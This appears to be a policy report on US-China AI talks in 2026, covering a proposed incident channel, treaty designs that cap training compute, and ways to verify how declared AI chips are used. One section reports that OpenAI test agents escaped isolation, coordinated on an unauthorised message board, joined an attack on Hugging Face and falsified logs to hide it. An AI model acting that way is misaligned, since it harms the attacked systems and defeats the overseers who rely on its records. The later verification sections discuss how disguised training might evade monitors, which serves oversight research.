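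Negotiators discussed AI again in September, during consultations on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, which is true only of the new series. Discussing AI alongside trade brings it to officials who can make decisions, but also makes it easier to use safety talks as leverage in a dispute over tariffs or chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

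Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its two commitments on AI. The governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents.

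China also announced the channel, and both governments promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing calls the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, but the different name has no practical effect. More importantly, the American text does not define an incident or set a date by which the channel must be working. It also does not require either government to change how its companies develop AI, and Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

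### The Shenzhen meeting and the "joint guardrails"

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

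Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's state news agency, as carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but that the ministry described no specific mechanism. It is unclear whether the exchange on testing took place.

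Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed "globalist regulation", and the next day he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. WGCU quoted him as saying of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

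The remark to Fox goes further than the promise of guardrails, which could mean only a hotline, because a regulation would bind American companies. But the president may consider few regulations moderate enough, because he judges them by their effect on share prices.

The only specific commitment from Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who worded it in different ways within one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part in choosing each target, while under the second a general could order an offensive and leave the choice of every target to software.

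No written statement from the talks includes the commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders' next chance to write it down should be the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so AI will have to compete with trade for their attention.

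### Why the governments wanted an incident channel

American laboratories gave both governments reasons to worry in 2026. In April, Anthropic published an assessment of Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Tech Times reported that these results helped put AI on the agenda in Beijing.

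The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that an AI system could also cause an incident nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA.

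The delay in tracing the attack matters most for diplomacy. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could have spent nine days investigating an attack from American computers while Washington truthfully denied knowing about it.

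Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more reason to suspect one after a similar breach.

### How a warning would travel

Neither government has published a design for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying each other of them, and technical staff to handle the messages.

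Suppose an American company is testing an agent meant to stay inside a closed network. The agent gets out and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it copies files and disrupts the system that schedules operations.

| Step | What the governments need | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Companies that watch their agents, and records the agents cannot alter | The company finds connections to Chengdu and stops the agent |
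| Domestic reporting | A rule on what companies must report, how fast and to whom | The company calls the American contact office within hours |
| Notification threshold | A shared test of what is serious enough | Delayed operations could harm patients, so the office decides to warn China |
| Contact point | Technical staff on duty at all hours in both countries | The office sends the times, the network addresses and instructions for removing the agent |
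| Protected information | Limits on what each side shares and how the other may use it | The company withholds the model, the hospital withholds patient records, and China uses the details only for repairs |

The company could easily fail to detect the intruder, and the hospital might notice it first, as Hugging Face did. The two governments must therefore also be able to ask each other questions through the channel. China could ask whether an American company recognised the intruder's addresses, and the American office would then need the authority to make companies check.

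Domestic reporting is also weak in the United States, because California's incident reports go to the state and the White House accord is not legally binding. A company worried about lawsuits or its share price could delay reporting an incident until it was certain, and by then the warning might be useless.

The threshold would determine which incidents the governments had to report. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer system in either country would be a likely trigger, so the Americans would have to report the intrusion even if it did no damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold provides earlier warnings but could overwhelm the staff with minor cases. A compromise would be to report any intrusion into a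 hospital, power grid or military network, and other intrusions only if they did serious damage. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks messages about incidents involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Whether the channel lasts may depend on how well both sides protect information. Triolo expects it to be useful in tense periods only if each side trusts the other with sensitive details. Explaining how the agent got in would help the hospital, but it would also reveal a flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. The Americans could first send instructions for closing the flaw and later explain how the agent found it.

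Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 intrusions are accidents and 50 are deliberate attacks. The other government reports 40 of the accidents, and falsely reports 5 of the attacks as accidents. If Beijing receives a warning, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent (5 out of 45). If it receives none, the chance rises to 82 per cent (45 out of 55). An intrusion without a warning is therefore more alarming once a channel exists, and a company that is slow to tell its government about an accident could make it look like an attack.

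If governments disguised their attacks as accidents 80 per cent of the time, the recipient would learn nothing from a warning. Including instructions for removing the agent would make a false warning less attractive, because a real attacker would have to give up its access.

The arrangement works best for closed models, because their developers can check the records and switch the model off. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese open model and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio, the developer has no records to check and cannot switch the model off, so Beijing might learn of the attack from Washington.

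### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Washington and Moscow faced similar problems during the Cold War and tried two remedies. One was a direct teletype link, which they set up in 1963 after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The link imposed no rules on what either side's forces could do.

Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, the United States sent aircraft to help the ship and used the line to tell Moscow why. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

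The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement changed how American and Soviet warships behaved. They had been following and harassing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep out of each other's way, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and to meet every year to review complaints. Naval officers, who understood the manoeuvres, handled most of this without involving their leaders.

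The AI channel is more like the hotline than the 1972 agreement, because it would pass on news of an accident without making one less likely. An AI version of the 1972 agreement could require companies to keep agents with hacking skills off the open internet during tests, and have technical staff from both countries review incidents every year. It would be harder to enforce than the original, because a hospital may not know whose agent is in its network, whereas a captain could usually see whose ship had come too close. Governments also command their own navies, but private companies run most of the agents.

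A communication channel helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing may refuse to talk in order to show displeasure, or because it fears that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. A technical office that had to acknowledge every message within an hour, whatever the state of relations, would be harder to use for political signals.

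### China's UN proposals and the smaller states

China's foreign ministry calls the bilateral talks an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the UN to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. A year later Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at Shanghai's annual AI conference.

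The Trump administration prefers agreements it can negotiate directly. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

Each country's position fits its interests. Many developing countries want cheap AI, which China's open models offer, so a forum in which those countries have most of the votes would suit China. The United States leads in technology and would gain less from rules written by a majority. Supporting the UN also places few limits on China while no UN body can inspect Chinese laboratories. Beijing's proposals would not restrain anyone unless it accepted such inspections.

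In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Neither can give orders to a company, but the panel could supply technical judgments that come from neither Washington nor Beijing.

The September text does not require Washington to warn Australia about an American agent, or Kenya about a Chinese one, so smaller states need some arrangement of their own. They could ask to join the channel between Washington and Beijing, or set up a similar one among themselves. They could also require companies to report incidents as a condition of doing business, as the European Union does for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A country with a small market could not do this alone, because a company might leave.

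Some of these states have more leverage. A treaty on compute could not work without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, because of their place in the chip supply chain. Malaysia and the Gulf states host data centres that either side might use to get around a limit. These governments could offer to cooperate in return for a say in the rules, or at least access to the models that members were still allowed to build.

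### From warnings to limits

Of the possible agreements, one requiring governments to notify each other of accidents would restrict them least. They could keep all their models and chips, and would have to disclose only accidents that the other side might discover anyway.

Shared testing would be a more demanding form of cooperation. The two countries could compare methods for testing whether a model can break into networks, help make a biological weapon or escape its test environment. Sharing these methods reveals little about any particular model. Sharing the test questions on biological weapons could give useful information to people who would misuse it, and sharing results would show a rival how far ahead a laboratory was. The countries could start more safely by testing the same openly available model and comparing their findings. If the findings differed, they would learn whose tests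 had missed something without exposing a secret system.

Limits on specific uses would stop governments or companies from doing things they might want to do. They include the understanding on military decisions and proposals to keep AI from attacking nuclear command on its own initiative. Bessent has suggested keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors. Neither government wants criminals to have these models, but the promise would be hard to keep because anyone can download an open Chinese model. Beijing would have to stop its companies from releasing the weights of their most dangerous models, and those companies would lose foreign users as a result. American companies would have to protect their weights well enough to stop a determined thief.

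Limits on training go furthest, since they would stop companies from building certain models for any purpose. They would also do the most to prevent a developer from building a system it cannot control, a danger the milder agreements do not address.

### Four designs for limiting training

Treaty designers usually measure a training run by the total number of calculations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 H100s take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s almost ten months.

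Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 that set specific limits: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. The table converts their limits on processing speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

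| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

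The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Al Ramiah would have prohibited that training run, while Miotti and Aguirre would have required a licence for it. Scher and colleagues also cap later training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a permitted model.

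A low limit on compute leaves a wider margin of safety but subjects far more people to inspection. A university might own 16 H100s, whereas only a large company or a state could assemble 100,000. A high limit is easier to administer but might permit the system it was meant to prevent. It also protects less over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any threshold would have to keep falling. A treaty would therefore need a way to revise its numbers quickly, but governments may be reluctant to let a committee of experts tighten a rule they had signed.

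The proposals also enforce their limits differently. Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities with on-site inspectors and have an authority approve large training runs beforehand. Miotti and colleagues would use inspectors, license developers, and require companies that rent out compute to check who their customers are. Aguirre relies on licences, advance approval and mathematical proof of what a developer has trained. All three include a way to switch chips off remotely. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead build limits into the chips and cap the number of chips that factories may produce.

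Membership matters most for the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. If either stayed out, the other would have to stop its own companies while its main rival carried on. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a coalition led by the two countries and inviting others to join. Miotti and colleagues would add international institutions, including a joint research laboratory, so that members could continue some advanced research.

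Scher and Al Ramiah rely on export controls for countries that refuse to join. Members would withhold AI chips and the equipment to make them, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict some other chips and stop outsiders from renting compute in members' data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten list no such measures for the other two proposals. A company could avoid a treaty that lacked these measures by moving to a country outside it and continuing there. Because the supply chain is concentrated, the measures would make it very hard for an outsider to catch up, though it would keep the chips it already had. Countries that had no part in writing the rules might see the treaty as a cartel, which gives the founders a reason to share the benefits of permitted AI.

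The form of the limit would also determine which country gives up more. A limit on each country's total compute would favour the United States. A limit on the compute used in each training run would stop American companies first, because they are ahead, and let Chinese companies catch up. Beijing should therefore prefer the limit on training runs, and Washington would probably ask for something in return, such as a promise not to publish the weights of models near the limit.

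A treaty also has to settle what happens when a member breaks it. The other members could cut off the violator's chip supply, but this would hurt China more than the United States. Beijing might insist on a penalty that would hurt Washington just as much, or keep the right to leave and resume training immediately.

### Bad faith and shared danger

McGuire wrote before the Beijing summit that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and mainly wants better access to chips. He based this on the Biden-era talks, saying that China's first priority in them was to catch up. Before Trump's visit, Kratsios also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

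McGuire was in a position to know how the earlier talks went, but his account comes from one side. China's interest in export controls is also weak evidence of bad faith. The controls are the American AI policy that affects China most, and a government that wants chips can also fear losing control of AI.

Beijing also has grounds for distrust. Bessent said in May that the United States was able to talk "because we are in the lead". In November the Commerce Department restricted China's use of rented chips three days before the leaders met. Agreements between the two governments also tend to be vague. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals in 2025 fell apart because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

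The case for limited agreements does not require either side to trust the other's motives. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement less than three weeks after Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. They went ahead because a collision between warships could hurt both countries, whoever was winning elsewhere. Xi similarly argued in Washington that competition in AI gave the two countries even more reason to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

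How much cheating matters depends on what the cheater could gain. A government that secretly trained a far stronger model while its rival held back might gain a lasting advantage, whereas one that hides an accident gains little and risks being taken for an attacker. McGuire's warning is therefore a strong argument against a training treaty that relies on promises, but a weak one against an incident channel. He accepts part of this, and told a panel that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

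A government could abuse a channel by flooding it with trivial reports, asking questions designed to reveal how well the other side monitors its networks, or using the existence of talks to resist stricter measures. Regular practice would expose some of these problems with little effort. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages around the clock. American and Chinese staff could start with a mock warning about a fictional hospital to see how long a reply takes.

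## Checking that declared AI chips are used as agreed

A treaty that limits training would need a way to check compliance. It might, for example, allow a data centre to run finished models but not train new ones, so that a country could keep using its AI during a pause in training. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists almost the same rule among the claims that inspectors might one day check.

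Checking the rule takes five steps. The operator declares what its chips do, and inspectors measure what the chips actually do. The inspectors then compare the two and, if they do not match, raise an alarm and investigate the cause. Most of the equipment for this has so far only been designed, simulated or tested on single chips.

### Four claims behind one rule

The operator's declaration would list its large clusters of AI chips and describe how it uses them. For an inference-only data centre, it would name the models, the software that runs them and any other work the chips do. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking such a declaration into four claims:

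| Claim to check | What it means for the inference-only data centre |
|---|---|
| The operator describes its declared work accurately | The answers it attributes to a model really came from that model |
| The declared work follows the rules | None of the declared work is training |
| The declared chips do no other large-scale work | No group of chips trains a model while supposedly answering users |
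| There are no undeclared clusters | The operator has no second set of chips elsewhere |

Inspectors need to be able to check all four claims. If they would catch 95 per cent of violations of three claims but only 40 per cent of violations of the fourth, a government that knew this would cheat on the fourth, and the whole system would catch about 40 per cent of violations. A chip's response time can help confirm where it is, but not what work it is doing.

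Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller violations could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three are technical: security functions on the chips, taps on the network, and outside sensors combined with re-running samples of the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

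The layers are more useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's security functions would not affect a power meter outside the chip. If three layers each missed 30 per cent of violations, independently of one another, fewer than 3 per cent of violations would get past all three.

### Evidence from the chip itself

An AI chip could keep a record of its own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, naming the model, code and data used. In the inference-only data centre, the certificates should show finished models producing answers and no job that changes a model's weights.

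A related function, Confidential Computing, can run an agreed program on secret data and prove that the results came from that program. An inspector could use it to test a model without obtaining the weights. The UK's AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

This layer would give inspectors the most detail, but they would have to trust the chip they were inspecting. American inspectors in China might depend on chips that Huawei designed, and Chinese inspectors in the United States on Nvidia's. Chips can also have flaws that the manufacturer did not intend. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

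Important parts of this layer do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and reported no working prototype of a meter that securely counts a chip's operations. An H100 has counters for finding faults, but they offer little protection against an operator who wants to change the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure functions, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence.

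### Recording the traffic

Inspectors can attach separate devices to the data centre so that they do not have to trust the AI chips. One such device, a network tap, copies data travelling along a cable. During large training runs, chips stop about once a second to share updates to the model, which they do not need to do during inference. Taps between the chips could therefore reveal traffic that does not fit the declared work.

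Both sides would need to trust the taps. The operator would worry that a tap could leak secrets, and the inspectors would worry that someone could tamper with it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine. They also suggest that inspectors open a random sample of devices to look for changes.

Tapping every link between chips would give inspectors the most information, but engineers would have to redesign hardware that sits beside the chips or in the same package. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors also need the operator to share the key.

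Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The system would work as follows:

1. The taps compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enter or leave, much like the fingerprints that could protect records of drone strikes.
2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
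3. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints and ask for the matching data, which go to a secure facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints, then re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without electronics, let each side check the other's equipment. The operator can confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them on the way.

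The inspectors would not have to examine every record. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed is the same whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion.

Taps at the boundary are meant to make it hard to get the results of training out of the building unnoticed. They would not directly reveal the training itself, so inspectors would still need evidence from the chips, the internal network or the power supply. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the building had no other connection to the outside.

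Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Existing equipment performs similar tasks at that higher speed, and the researchers expect that a small team of engineers will need a few months to build a demonstration device.

### Power readings and repeated work

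Power meters provide less detail than taps, but inspectors can add them to existing data centres and read them without relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the model's weights.

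An error rate of 3 per cent is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so each chip would receive about 520 wrong labels per day.

Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computing has taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an A100 chip used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the data and the number format. The same energy reading can therefore fit very different amounts of work. The upper limit on hidden work is

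unexplained energy ÷ the least energy one hidden operation needs.

Re-running samples of the declared work reduces the amount of energy that inspectors can't account for. Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of energy, and its declared work could have needed anywhere from 80 to 100. Up to 20 units could then have powered hidden work. If inspectors re-run samples and find that the declared work needs 98 to 100 units, no more than 2 units could have powered hidden work, a tenth of the earlier limit.

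In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because they measured capacity in the declared number format, and chips process some formats faster. Under the most restrictive conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work was 5.9 per cent of capacity.

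Whether 5.9 per cent is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold for banning training. If the figure applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest threshold in the four treaty proposals, in about 20 days. Reaching 10²⁷, the highest, would take more than 50 years. The method is therefore much better suited to enforcing a high threshold than a low one at a single site. The measurements came from A100s in a laboratory, using the chips' own energy counters, so the figure for an outside meter at a working data centre could differ.

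Re-running samples of the operator's work would also test whether the operator had described it accurately. The operator would keep the models, inputs and outputs, and the inspectors would choose samples to repeat on a "trusted cluster" of chips that they supplied and ran. The operator would control what information left the room. If the declared model and input produced the recorded output, that part of the declaration would probably be true.

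Small differences in rounding can change a model's output, which makes results harder to compare. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems can already repeat inference exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. DeepSeek has published software meant to give identical outputs however an operator groups requests.

With this layer, inspectors can rely on their own meters and chips instead of the operator's. But nobody has yet built the trusted clusters or suitable tamper-resistant sensors. Researchers also need better ways to predict how much power and time a declared job should take. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

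### The test on one H200

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings. By November such a rate was available for a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew over 23.4 hours. In some recordings the chip did permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle). In others it trained a small language model, either openly or disguised as permitted work.

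Kimpson built the detector using only recordings of permitted work. The software learned the usual patterns in these recordings and scored each new five-second period by how much it differed from them. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the scores from a separate set of permitted recordings were above it. An alarm started when the scores for three out of five consecutive periods exceeded the threshold, so one odd reading could not trigger it.

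On the test day, the chip alternated between declared inference and training episodes that lasted 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The detection result is strong for a first test, but 47 of the 188 episodes began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson counted those episodes as detected because the monitor flagged few of the gaps between episodes in the same recordings. Even a perfect score on 188 independent episodes would be compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 1.6 per cent.

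The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only false alarm occurred during this idle time. The monitor raised none during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it. All the AI work used one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a frontier model.

An alarm means the chip is doing something unlike its declared work, which may or may not be training. When the H200 did undeclared non-AI calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. In the inference-only data centre, a weather simulation could set off the same alarm as a forbidden training run. An agreement could require the operator to declare weather simulations too, but the inspectors would then need recordings of them.

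### Why the reference recordings matter

The monitor compares new readings with the reference recordings, so it works only if inspectors can trust those recordings, which must include every kind of permitted work and no forbidden work.

Inspectors would usually notice if the reference left out something permitted, because the monitor would keep raising alarms. When Kimpson used a reference without idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Including forbidden work in the reference is more dangerous, because the monitor can then treat similar work as normal and raise no alarm.

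Inspectors therefore need to control how the operator's chips produce the reference. They should record it over several days, since monitors using short references from single days flagged an average of 29 per cent of ordinary inference on other days. They also need to run known examples of forbidden work from time to time to check that the monitor still flags them. These examples should resemble the violations that most worry inspectors, because a monitor that catches obvious training may miss other kinds of violation.

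Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because they must establish that a reference warhead is genuine before they compare another warhead with it. AI inspectors would have to authenticate references repeatedly, because a commercial data centre may serve many models and replace them often, and each new kind of work would need a new recording. Kimpson did not test how quickly this burden would grow.

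### From one false alarm to 27,000 a day

A false alarm every 8.8 hours may be tolerable for one chip. If inspectors monitored 10,000 chips separately and each had the same rate, they would get

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

At ten minutes per alarm, dealing with them would take about 4,500 hours of work a day, or nearly 570 people on eight-hour shifts.

One alarm is too few to establish a firm rate. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with about 700 to 150,000 a day across 10,000 chips. The range for busy chips is even wider. Kimpson gives an upper limit of 6.3 false alarms per hour for declared inference, which would mean 1.5 million a day, but the true rate could also be close to zero.

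Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for many alarms at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and chips raised them independently, about three of the 10,000 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment, so 500 simultaneous alarms would almost certainly have a common cause. That cause could still be innocent, such as a new version of a permitted model. The operator could avoid that alarm by declaring the update beforehand and letting inspectors record a new reference.

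Inspectors could also require a second kind of evidence. Suppose a network monitor raised false alarms as often as the power monitor, and inspectors responded only when both raised an alarm for the same chip within a minute of each other. If their false alarms were independent, the number of false alarms requiring a response would fall from 27,000 to about 100 a day. It would fall less if a software update could trigger both monitors. Inspectors would also miss any training that only one monitor detected.

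A meter could also measure the whole building's power for longer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their meter identifies training by its regular rhythm, as chips alternate between calculating and sharing updates. In five-minute observations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms a day for the whole building.

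Observing for a full day reduced the simulated false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm every 1,000 days. The method still detected at least 87 per cent of day-long training runs that used the most effective disguise in the study. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

A large training run lasts for months, so inspectors can accept a day's delay and benefit more from fewer false alarms than from a response within seconds. But the researchers tested the method only on simulated power readings because they had no recordings from a real multi-chip facility. Other computing tasks with a similar power rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

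### What happens after an alarm

Suppose 600 chips in the inference-only data centre trigger an alarm at two in the morning that lasts six hours. The inspectors would first check their sensors and ask the operator for an explanation. If the operator said it had installed a new version of a declared model, the inspectors could check this against its maintenance records and the time the alarm started.

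The inspectors could then select fingerprints of the traffic from those six hours and re-run some of the declared work. If the outputs matched and the work accounted for the energy used, the alarm probably had a harmless cause, and the inspectors would need a new reference recording. If the operator could not produce the data, or much of the energy remained unexplained, they would have grounds to investigate further.

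Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in increasingly demanding steps, starting with requests for clarification and a focused investigation and moving to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips or partial penalties. A treaty could also make it a violation for an operator to refuse to cooperate with an investigation. Under nuclear safeguards, too, an anomaly starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove that a state has broken the rules.

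The treaty would have to set deadlines for these steps. It would also have to define training precisely enough to settle borderline cases, such as when a customer slightly adjusts a finished model for its own use. Otherwise, even if inspectors established exactly what the chips had done, the governments could still disagree about whether it was allowed.

### Pilots and a full-scale test

Two pilots are moving from single chips to racks of servers. Amodo is building a system to re-run declared work, with network taps on a rack of H200s. The system uses DiFR, which checks a model's outputs while allowing for small differences between runs. Amodo is also working on packet fingerprints, power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory.

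Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. The red team also controls the test plan, which makes it harder for Lucid to choose only tests that its equipment will pass.

Amodo's account describes both projects as under way and gives no results. Amodo also has a stake in the field, since it develops such equipment and provided the H200 used in both single-chip studies.

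A test on a full data centre would first have to establish the false-alarm rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 10,000 chips would raise no more than one false alarm a day, testers would need about 720,000 chip-hours without a false alarm, which would take 82 years on one chip but three days on 10,000. The test should still last for months, because alarms on different chips may share a cause, and three days might not include a hardware failure, a new model or a sudden rise in customer traffic.

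The test would also have to show that:

- the checks detect training spread across many chips, including attempts designed by an independent red team
- the declared work accounts for the measured computing closely enough to enforce the treaty's limit
- the reference recordings remain reliable as the operator changes its models and equipment
- inspectors can resolve the alarms with the staff and time available
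- the equipment does not slow the data centre so much that operators refuse to use it
- American and Chinese experts can examine the same equipment and reach the same conclusion from its records.

Governments can start such tests without a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilots with AI companies and government AI institutes. An inference-only data centre would be a sensible place to begin, because the operator could declare a few models and add others once the checks worked.

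## Finding undeclared chips and protecting secrets during inspection

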